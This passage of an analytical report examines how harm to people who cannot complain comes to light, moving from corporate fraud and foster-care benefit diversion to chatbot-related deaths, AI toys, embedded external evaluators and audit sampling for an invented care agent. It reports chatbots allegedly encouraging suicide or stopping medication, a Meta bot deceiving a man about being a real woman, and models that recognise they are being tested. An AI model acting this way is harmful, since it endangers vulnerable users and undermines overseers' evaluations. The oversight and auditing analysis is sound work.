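For example, if investigators caught fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, the true rate at the other companies must also have been 3%, and normal scrutiny found a third of the fraud there. The actual estimates of the share found ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the definition of fraud. The researchers' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

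The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients, which included Enron, were no more prone to fraud than other companies. From 1998 to 2000, they did not look significantly more fraudulent on any of eight measures. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of discovered misconduct. The true detection rate would be higher than a third if Andersen's clients were in fact worse, and lower if the scrutiny missed some of their frauds, as it probably did.

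The best estimate combines two fairly small samples, 21 frauds that auditors detected and 168 corrections to company accounts, which aren't necessarily frauds. The detection rate for securities fraud was 0.29 in smaller companies and 0.47 in large ones. The researchers think this is because smaller companies have less money to attract lawyers. If they're right, lawyers have even less reason to take the case of an old woman with $60,000 in savings.

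The two studies together give a rough detection rate for employees. Employees exposed 27 of the 216 known frauds, or 12.5%. If between a third and a half of all frauds come to light, employees expose about 4% to 6% of the total, even though they detect more frauds than any other group outside the boardroom.

Courts could create a similar test for guardianship. When a guardian dies, a successor takes over the accounts and has a strong reason to report any missing money, because they could otherwise be blamed for it. If courts recorded what successors found, researchers could compare this with the thefts discovered among similar guardians who stayed in place. The comparison would miss any theft that the old records also hid from the successor.

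### What a detector needs

The corporate cases suggest that people expose wrongdoing when they can see the facts, understand them, have a reason to speak and expect to be able to bear the consequences. Employees can usually see the facts, but in a guardianship company each employee may see only some of them. A care assistant may know that a client never had physiotherapy, while only the bookkeeper knows that the client paid for it.

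Money can be a strong reason to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in industries that bill the government heavily, such as healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards encouraged weak lawsuits, which were less common in healthcare. But when a guardian steals private savings, the government has usually lost nothing, so this reward isn't available.

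Employees fare worst on protection. Of the 27 employees, ten hid their identity, and 14 of the 17 who were named said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These figures cover only people who chose to speak, so others who expected worse may have kept quiet. Ayudando's accountant had the facts and the skill to understand them, but he stayed silent for five years.

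Auditors also risk losing the client when they expose a fraud. Half of those who did so lost it within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at fraudulent companies where somebody else exposed the fraud. Courts can avoid this problem by paying auditors directly, so that guardians cannot hire or dismiss them.

Unlike employees, journalists seem to benefit in their careers from exposing a fraud. Within a year, 18% of the 17 journalists in the study had been promoted, compared with 10% of their colleagues in similar jobs, and none had been demoted. But journalists lack employees' access to information, so they need a source or open records. Sealing guardianship files takes away the records and may also silence sources, because a relative who hands over a sealed report could be breaking a court order.

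Courts have good reasons to seal some of these files, which contain diagnoses and bank details. They could protect that information and still publish each guardian's name, number of clients, fees and overdue reports. Those details would have been enough to draw attention to Judith Widener in Nebraska.

### States that kept foster children's benefits

Some foster children receive Social Security payments because they have a disability or because a parent has died or is disabled. A representative payee manages the money for them. The Marshall Project's *Decades After Leaving Foster Care, She Learned She Was Owed Benefits* (2022) reports that state foster care agencies routinely applied for this role, although federal rules give preference to a parent, foster parent, relative or family friend. The agencies then used the benefits to repay themselves for care that the law required them to provide,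 and that foster children without benefits received for free.

Lawyers already knew about this practice. Dan Keffeler, whose mother died when he was 12, challenged Washington State for taking his benefits, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could take them. In 2006 Daniel Hatcher, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, published an article criticising the practice. According to the university, a draft had already led to a front-page story in the New York Times that February. The practice continued, and a 2021 report from the University of San Diego still described it as "largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades".

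In April 2021 NPR, the US public radio network, and The Marshall Project, a non-profit news organisation, published a joint investigation. The Marshall Project's *Foster Care Agencies Take Millions of Dollars Owed to Kids* (2021) reported that agencies in at least 49 states and Washington, D.C., searched children's files for a disability or a dead parent so that they could apply for the benefits. The reporters had hundreds of pages of contracts between states and private consultants, unpublished figures from the research group Child Trends, and Social Security data for ten states that a member of Congress had obtained.

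Shapiro (2021), in *Consultants Help States Find And Keep Money That Should Go To Foster Kids*, describes the stacks of state contracts and proposals that Hatcher had collected, some of which discussed ranking children by how much money they would bring in. In a 2013 proposal to hire a consultant, Alaska said it wanted to sign up at least 50 more foster children a year, which would raise over $400,000. Maximus, the company that won the work, received about $1,600 for each child whose benefits Social Security approved. A worker on such contracts, who asked not to be named, told the reporters that he never met the children whose records he searched.

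Others had therefore detected the practice before journalists reported it. The journalists added a national total and accounts from people who had lost money, and they brought both to a much larger audience than a law review has.

### Why the children did not object

The agencies almost never told the children, their lawyers or their families about the money. Malerie Shockley was 18, pregnant and living in a tent in Anchorage when a caseworker told her that Alaska had been cashing her disability cheques, worth about $700 a month. Justin Kasieta, whose father had died, questioned his caseworker for months before he realised that he was "effectively going to be forced to pay for" his own foster care. Mencarini (2026), in *Michigan under pressure to end 'orphan tax' on benefits for foster youth*, puts his loss at about $18,000 over three years.

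Learning the truth later didn't necessarily help. Hatcher represented a young woman in Maryland who found out after she had left care and become homeless. A court rejected her claim because she had appealed too late (Shapiro, 2021, *Movement Grows For States To Give Back Federal Funds Owed To Foster Children*).

Many adults knew that agencies were taking foster children's benefits, including agency managers and the consultants' staff. But the practice was official policy, so an employee would achieve little by reporting it to the managers who had adopted it. Delaware's child welfare director defended it by comparing it to a parent spending a child's benefits on the child's living costs. The comparison is fair for food and rent, but the state had already accepted the duty to pay for foster care, and it did so for children without benefits.

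Carolina Journal's *Are states diverting foster kids' benefits?* explains that payees must use a child's benefits for that child and save whatever is left over. Social Security had told states that spending the money on foster care was acceptable, so a routine audit could have traced every dollar and found no breach. Auditors check whether people followed the rules, so better auditing can't solve this kind of problem, and someone else has to ask whether the rules are fair to the child.

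### The sums and the reforms

The 2021 investigation found that agencies had taken more than $165 million in 2018, and that the true figure was probably much higher. Kasieta now campaigns against the practice, and Kasieta (2026), in *End the Orphan Tax*, cites a Congressional Research Service figure of $179 million for the same year. Even Social Security didn't have complete information on which of its beneficiaries were in foster care, according to FREOPP's *Why Are States' Governments Taking Foster Children's Social Security Benefits?*

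Maryland had passed the first law against the practice in 2018, after lobbying by Hatcher and others. The law protects 40% of a child's benefits from age 14, rising to 100% at 18. Several more states acted after the 2021 investigation. In December 2025 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency in charge of child welfare, wrote to 39 governors asking them to stop taking survivor benefits, which go to children who have lost a parent. Only 11 states had stopped by then (ACF, 2025).

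By 16 November 2026 the number was 41, according to a press release from its parent department, HHS (2026). Some of these changes were very recent. Peterson (2026) had reported West Virginia's decision only three days earlier, in *West Virginia will stop intercepting survivors' benefits from foster kids*. Federal officials were still pressing Maryland that month because its pioneering law protected only part of the money, according to WCBM's *Federal officials urge Maryland to stop diverting foster children's survivor benefits* (2026).

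About 30 states changed course in the 11 months after the federal letters, compared with at most 11 in the previous four and a half years. Official pressure seems to have achieved much more than publicity alone. But Alex Adams, who sent the letters, first learned of the practice from an article that a colleague sent him when he ran Idaho's health and welfare department. According to Michigan Public's *Trump administration tells states to end 'orphan tax' on foster kids* (2026), he at first thought it could not be happening, but his staff told him it was.

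The reform also covers only survivor benefits, which Adams estimates at about $34 million a year nationally, roughly a fifth of the $165 million in the 2021 investigation. The two figures come from different years and sources, but most of the $165 million was probably disability payments. States still take these payments, which are harder to save for a child because Supplemental Security Income, the main disability programme for poor children, limits how much a recipient can keep. Solving this would probably require Congress to act.

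### A household with one carer and no employees

The evidence from companies applies best to guardians who operate much like companies. Ayudando had employees who saw the accounts, and a foster care agency has caseworkers who can compare one home with another. But most guardians are relatives or friends, and a son who looks after his mother has no bookkeeper who could report him.

In the ACFE survey, employees' tips exposed about 24% of the frauds, and internal audit and management review found another 28%. A family guardianship has none of these channels, which together detected about half of the frauds in organisations, unless a court provides a substitute. Customers gave a fifth of the tips, but the closest equivalent in a guardianship is the person under guardianship, who may not know that anything is missing.

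Of the groups that report other frauds, vendors are the most promising for detecting abuse by guardians. A nursing home notices unpaid bills, as one did in the Eric Watts case in Texas, and a pharmacist may notice that nobody has collected a prescription. Vendors can speak up more easily because they don't depend on the guardian for their whole income. However, they see only one part of the person's life, and they need to know whom to call.

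A paid carer who comes to the house sees far more, but the guardian can fire her. An anonymous hotline does little to protect her if she is the only carer, because the guardian will guess who called. She would be safer if court visitors went to every home on a regular schedule and spoke privately with carers, because the guardian could not be sure she had said anything.

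## How AI harm to people who cannot complain has come to light

Guardians write the accounts that are supposed to reveal any theft they commit. Chatbot providers usually store every conversation word for word, so good evidence of harm exists from the first day. But in most publicly known cases, a relative was the first to read that evidence and raise the alarm, often after someone had died.

### Cuts to home care in Arkansas

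One of the best-known early cases involved an algorithm that allotted home care in Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses there decided how many hours of care disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, should get. The state then handed the decision to the algorithm, which sorted people into categories by their answers to a questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

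The clients noticed the problem first, and many of them phoned Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help. Its lawyers heard the same story often enough to suspect the system and sue. The lawsuit revealed that the software did not handle cerebral palsy correctly and had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours as a result, usually too few. In 2018 a judge stopped the state from using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The state moved to a different assessment the following year.

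This harm was unusually easy to detect because Dobbs knew how many hours of care she had lost and could use a phone. A man with dementia in the same programme might have noticed only that the carer came less often. But he could still benefit from her complaint, because the same faulty software calculated everybody's hours. One person's complaint about an algorithm can expose an error that affects thousands, whereas a court that discovers a guardian's theft from one client usually learns nothing about other guardians.

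### Teenagers and chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His parents had seen him withdraw and sent him to a therapist, but they didn't know how attached he was to the chatbot. After his death, his mother, Megan Garcia, learned what the messages contained, and she sued the company that October.

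Two Texas families sued over a chatbot app in December 2024. One mother had searched her autistic 17-year-old son's phone and found messages in which a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other family said their daughter had started using the app at age nine and encountered sexual content there.

Character.AI added a pop-up with a suicide helpline number around the time of Garcia's lawsuit. It barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with several families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

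In the case against OpenAI, the company's own software may have detected the danger before anyone in the family did. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His father searched Adam's phone for an explanation and found long conversations with ChatGPT about methods of suicide. His parents sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

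If the complaint is right, the software's routine check flagged Adam's case, but the flags didn't reach anyone who acted on them, so his father was still the first to detect the harm. The response also failed in the York study, where social workers heard repeated concerns about Alex and Daniel's foster carer. A filter that reads only the user's messages can detect that the user is suicidal, but not that the chatbot is making things worse.

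Having a person review every flag would take a large staff, but not an impossibly large one for a company of OpenAI's size. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff. Software could put the most worrying cases first.

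OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 that let a parent link their account to a teenager's. The company may alert the parent if it detects signs of serious distress. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. Both OpenAI's controls and the federal inquiry came after parents had sued.

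Harm to adults has also come to light through lawsuits. In October 2026 the parents of a Seattle woman sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over allegedly fatal advice about seizure medication (WPXI, *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death*, 2026). They say ChatGPT encouraged her to stop taking the medication, according to Hill's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). She had died eight months earlier, in February. A self-harm filter could easily miss the kind of harm they allege, because a question about changing a prescription looks like thousands of harmless ones.

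CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that another mother is suing over her daughter's suicide, claiming that the chatbot's design led to the death.

These lawsuits are weak evidence of how often relatives detect harm from chatbots. Such a case requires a relative who can unlock the phone, messages that nobody has deleted, and a lawyer who thinks the case is worth bringing. A death makes all of this more likely. If a chatbot had only persuaded the Seattle woman to skip a few doses, her parents might never have looked.

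### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A US senator opened an investigation within days, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies to warn them about harm to children.

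Reuters made Meta's chatbot rules public, but many people inside the company already knew about them, including the legal, policy and engineering staff who had approved them. Checking the chatbots against those rules would not have flagged a flirtatious reply to a child, because the rules allowed it. An audit of the state agencies that kept foster children's benefits could have missed the harm in the same way.

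Reuters also reported the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke and who had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" assured him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he packed a bag to visit her. His wife feared somebody was luring him to the city to rob him, and she and their daughter tried to stop him. He fell on the way and died a few days later.

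Wongbandue's relatives found the messages on his phone and gave them to Reuters. They had noticed something wrong before he left but mistook it for an ordinary scam, an easy mistake to make without seeing the chatbot's messages. Wongbandue had no complaint because he believed he had met someone who liked him. Of these victims, he most resembles a person with dementia, and he had the advantage of living with a wife who asked where he was going.

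### Talking toys

Young children are not supposed to have accounts with most chatbots, but some talk to them through toys. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in longer conversations. The manufacturer, FoloToy, suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. The bear was back on sale by the end of the month, after what FoloToy called a safety review.

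In January 2026, Wired reported a different kind of harm from another toy, a talking dinosaur made by Bondu. A mother who had ordered the dinosaurs for her children asked a neighbour, the security researcher Joseph Thacker, what he thought of them. It took him and a colleague, Joel Margolis, only a few minutes to discover that anyone with a Google account could read more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations on a Bondu website. Bondu took the site down when the researchers contacted it, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had read the transcripts.

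Neither discovery depended on a child complaining or being hurt. The consumer group bought a bear and asked it questions, and the mother was simply curious. A four-year-old can't know that a stranger can read what she told her toy dinosaur, so this kind of testing helps her far more than a complaints form. It works well for faults that every copy of a toy shares, but it would not reveal a problem that develops in a single toy, such as a bear that, after three months with a lonely boy, starts telling him to keep secrets from his mother.

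### Lists of AI incidents

Public lists of AI incidents offer a larger sample than these cases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies mostly on news reports, and the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, has a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both share the bias of press samples of guardianship cases, and they are likely to miss conversations that a company stopped in time, since it has little reason to publicise them.

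AI companies have the missing figures. If OpenAI or Character.AI published how many dangerous conversations its systems caught, how many it learned about from families, and what it did in each case, researchers could at least calculate what share of the known cases came to light through each channel.

### Assessors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 two AI companies began giving outsiders access to internal information. On 15 October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had given a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, what it calls employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals. Outsiders can read that material and publish their conclusions. The company also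 says that evaluators should not own shares in firms they evaluate.

METR's six-member team works in Anthropic's offices with much the same tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic has compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. The comparison is generous, because METR is there by agreement, without the legal authority that bank examiners have. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

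Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls within them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

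The redactions can still be extensive. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, which is broader than the categories announced in October. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers must therefore take much of the reasoning on trust, though they know that evidence is missing.

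OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. In October, Stan (2026) had reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets.

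*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, details the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI pays the computing costs but no fee, and it must approve the staff who take part. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

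Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and critics noticed that the program offered less. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

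Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours. It also makes conversations with worried employees less useful, and employees were the largest group of outside detectors in Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate fraud.

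The more important limit for children and people with dementia is what the assessors are looking for. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas of study, all about whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation, which are closer to what happened to Wongbandue, and may find weaknesses that affect every user. But in its pilot it will read transcripts from training and test runs, not customers' conversations with ChatGPT.

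Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in an announced check weaker evidence of how they treat real users. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this suspicion among the limits of testing before release.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

Laws in California and the European Union now require some AI companies to report harm to the authorities.

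| Rule | What companies report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, for developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents", mostly linked to catastrophic risk or loss of control | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 243, for companion chatbots | How many times they referred users to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to one person's health | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
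| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, as above | Duties for these systems postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. One woman's death after a chatbot talked her out of taking her medicine would not normally qualify.

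SB 243 addresses the harm in the lawsuits more directly. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. The yearly reports will contain totals and no names. A sudden fall in one company's referrals might lead an official to ask why, but nobody could use the figures to find a particular child.

In Europe, providers of the most powerful AI models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a single death can be enough to require a report. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a limit of ten days for reporting a death. But the provider must first know that the person died and that its model was involved, and it may see only that a customer has stopped logging in. In practice somebody, often a relative, has to make the connection and tell the company.

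The postponed duties matter most for systems like the one in Arkansas. EU law treats AI that decides who gets essential public benefits as high-risk, so serious incidents involving such a system would have to be reported to an authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this duty to December 2027 for these systems. The duty starts in August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules, which can include toys. An ordinary companion chatbot is generally not high-risk, so the duty won't cover it even after those dates.

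Both places also protect some employees who report problems. SB 53 covers staff who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A Meta employee troubled by the rules on flirting with children would have had to rely on California's older, more general protection for people who report suspected breaches of the law. Neither law is designed to protect someone who goes to a newspaper, which is how the Meta rules became public.

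The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission has run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025. People who go to the press get the directive's protection only in limited circumstances, such as when official channels have failed. The AI Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national authority. A daughter could therefore complain on behalf of her father if she knew what was in his conversations with a chatbot.

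### A user nobody else sees

Suppose a woman with early dementia lives alone and talks to a companion app every evening. Its replies support her belief that her son is trying to poison her, and she stops opening the door to him. She doesn't complain, because she likes the app and thinks it is protecting her.

Under the arrangements described above, no assessor inside the company would read her conversations. Her case would not count as a critical safety incident in California, and it would trigger a European report only if she came to serious harm and the provider found out why. An employee who saw her transcript might be alarmed, but somebody would have to choose it from millions. Her son would know that something was wrong, but like Wongbandue's wife, he could easily blame the wrong cause, particularly as suspicion of relatives can be a symptom of dementia.

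Of these channels, only the provider's own monitoring could detect the harm to her while it was happening, because only the provider has every message. The monitoring would need to check for a chatbot that reinforces a delusion as well as for a user who mentions suicide. The provider would also need someone to alert. OpenAI's alerts go to a parent who has linked an account with a teenager's, so they would not help a woman of 80. They may not help a foster child either, if the carer who would receive the alert is the person the child has been telling the chatbot about.

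## Designing independent detection around such AI systems

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays bills, fills in benefit forms and answers post for 10,000 adults with dementia. After a software update, the agent starts to mistake one kind of benefit renewal form for advertising and throws it away. Two months later, payments stop for 100 people, or 1% of the users, and none of them complains, because they never saw the form.

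The company is invented, and nobody has tested the safeguards below on a real service. They are inferences from how people discovered, or missed, abuse by guardians and foster carers.

### Records the company did not write

The agent's log would record the mistake only as an entry such as "advertisement, discarded", which looks like thousands of correct entries. A guardian's accounting has the same weakness, so reviewers need records from somebody else. The bank's payment records would show that a benefit had stopped arriving, and the benefits office's records would show that a form had never come back. Both should send their records straight to the reviewers, because a guardian can easily forge a bank statement, as Ayudando's owners did.

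A good log is still valuable. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) proposes a design for AI agents that help coordinate care at home. Parts of the agent's memory are append-only, so the software can add entries but can't change old ones. The system also keeps a task open until somebody confirms the result, since a sent message doesn't prove that anyone received it. In a simulation of 18 care problems, the design met its requirements in all 18, while one simpler design met them in two and another in one. The test involved no patients, so it doesn't show that the design makes care safer. The design also wouldn't have helped with the renewal forms, because the agent never recognised them as tasks.

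*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion article about a US bill called the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The company in the example could meet the first condition by depositing a copy of each day's log with an outside body, so that it could not quietly rewrite the log after a complaint.

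### People who can raise the alarm

Relatives noticed much of the known abuse by guardians, but many had trouble getting information or finding anyone who would listen. Each of the 10,000 users should therefore have at least one named outsider whom the company must notify of important changes, such as a benefit stopping or a new firm receiving regular payments. The uniform guardianship act has a similar notice rule for conservators' reports. The outsider also needs standing, meaning the right to have a complaint heard without first hiring a lawyer to prove an interest in the case.

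Medda and Gong observe that patients and carers are often the first to notice when coordination fails. In their design, a carer's concern opens a task that somebody must review, but it can't change what the agent is allowed to do. A nephew with mixed motives could therefore prompt a check of his aunt's account without being able to redirect her money.

Software could help the outsider. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) warns that companies will build "platform agents" that serve the company's interests, for instance by favouring its own products or those of firms that share revenue with it. The paper proposes "agent advocates", which the user controls and which act only for the user. If the agent in the example steered people towards a home-care firm that paid the agent's maker a commission, the payments would look correct in both the log and the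 bank's records, as they did for the Ventura County conservator who hired her husband's company. An advocate could detect that the care cost twice the local rate.

But a man with advanced dementia can't control an advocate. Somebody else would have to set it up, and if that person were an abusive guardian, the advocate would work for the abuser. The advocate would need a named overseer too, preferably someone who doesn't manage the man's care.

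The company's employees may know about a fault before any relative does. In Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate fraud, most of the named employees who spoke up said they had suffered for it. Staff therefore need a way to report anonymously to somebody outside the company. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and found that only three allowed anonymity. These systems mostly serve outside researchers, many of whom didn't know the systems existed.

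Random audits would give staff some cover too, since the company couldn't tell whether a call from an engineer had prompted a review.

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form that can send one report to several developers and databases at once. This helps when the fault lies in a model that other companies also use, because their agents may be throwing away the same renewal forms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would pass reports to anyone who subscribes to a topic, so a benefits agency could subscribe to all reports about lost payments. It also recommends a safe harbour, or legal protection, for researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

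### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

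The researchers then ran an experiment with 473 plants. According to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 plants entered a new system while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system reported more truthfully. Because these changes were made together, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone.

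AI companies are closer to the old system. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January.

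Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the most detailed proposal for private auditors of the most advanced AI. They want auditors to see confidential information, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do. They also warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may start approving its work without proper scrutiny. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but recommend more research before choosing one.

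Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, which can compromise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on one developer's policy blueprint, suggests that a government-run assessor could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading AI companies. That argument is weaker for the service in the example, because hundreds of firms might sell something similar.

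The Gujarat result supports funding this service through a levy. A public body could collect a fee for each user, assign reviewers at random and repeat some of their work. It would also need the power to enforce a deadline, because otherwise people could fall behind on their rent while nobody acts on a correct finding. Kormanik's clients went on losing money for years after people had raised concerns about him, and Minnesota's courts never scheduled a hearing in 11 of the cases that worried their auditors. For example, once reviewers had confirmed the fault, the company might have one day to stop discarding the forms and two weeks to get people's benefits restored or pay the difference itself.

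### What 300 case reviews can find

Suppose reviewers arrive unannounced, pick 300 of the 10,000 users at random and examine each one's log, letters and bank payments for the past three months. Even if the agent suspects a test, it can't improve the behaviour under review, because that behaviour has already happened.

If the agent has harmed 1% of users, each file has a 99% chance of belonging to somebody it hasn't harmed. The chance that all 300 do is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of including at least one harmed person is therefore:

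1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This assumes that reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. If they recognise only half of it, each file has a 0.5% chance of leading to a discovery, and the result is:

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%

Vets use similar calculations to decide whether a region's cattle are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal. Vets instead choose a "design prevalence", a low rate of infection that they want to be able to detect, and calculate how likely their sample would be to miss it. Whoever sets up the audit of the AI agent would have to make the same choice:

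| Share of users harmed | People harmed | Chance of a discovery if reviewers recognise all harm | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | Over 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 78% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | 14% |

If the reviewers can recognise half the cases of harm and find none, the company can conclude only that the agent is probably harming fewer than about 2% of users, which could still be almost 200 people. If the agent kept harming 1% of users, a second audit three months later, with a new sample, would raise the chance of detecting the harm from 78% to 95%.

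The audit is much better at discovering that a problem exists than at finding the people affected. On average, a sample of 300 contains three of the 100 harmed users and the reviewers recognise one or two of them, so the audit finds 1.5% of the people harmed. Its value depends on someone then searching all 10,000 logs for the same discarded form.

Reviewers are more likely to find harm if they know who is most at risk. Suppose that 1,000 of the users have no relative or friend in contact with them, and that 60 of the 100 harmed people are in this group because nobody else noticed the missing money. If reviewers take 150 files from the isolated group and 150 from everybody else, and still recognise harm in only half the files that show it, their chance of finding at least one case rises from 78% to 99%. If the harm is spread evenly, their chance stays at 78%. But if none of the isolated users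 has been harmed, it falls to about 57%, so reviewers shouldn't put all their effort into one group.

### Testing the reviewers with planted cases

The 50% recognition rate is a guess, but the outside body could measure it by inventing 40 users with realistic letters and bank records, giving each one a problem, and mixing their files with the 300 real ones. If the reviewers caught 20 of the problems, the estimated rate would be 50%, but with only 40 test cases the true rate could be between about 35% and 65%. The chance of detecting a harm that affects 1% of users would then be between 65% and 86%.

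People often do badly on tests like this. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal asked 607 reviewers to take part and gave them medical papers containing nine deliberate major errors. The reviewers found 2.6 on average, or 29%. If the reviewers of the AI agent did no better, their chance of detecting a 1% harm would be about 58%.

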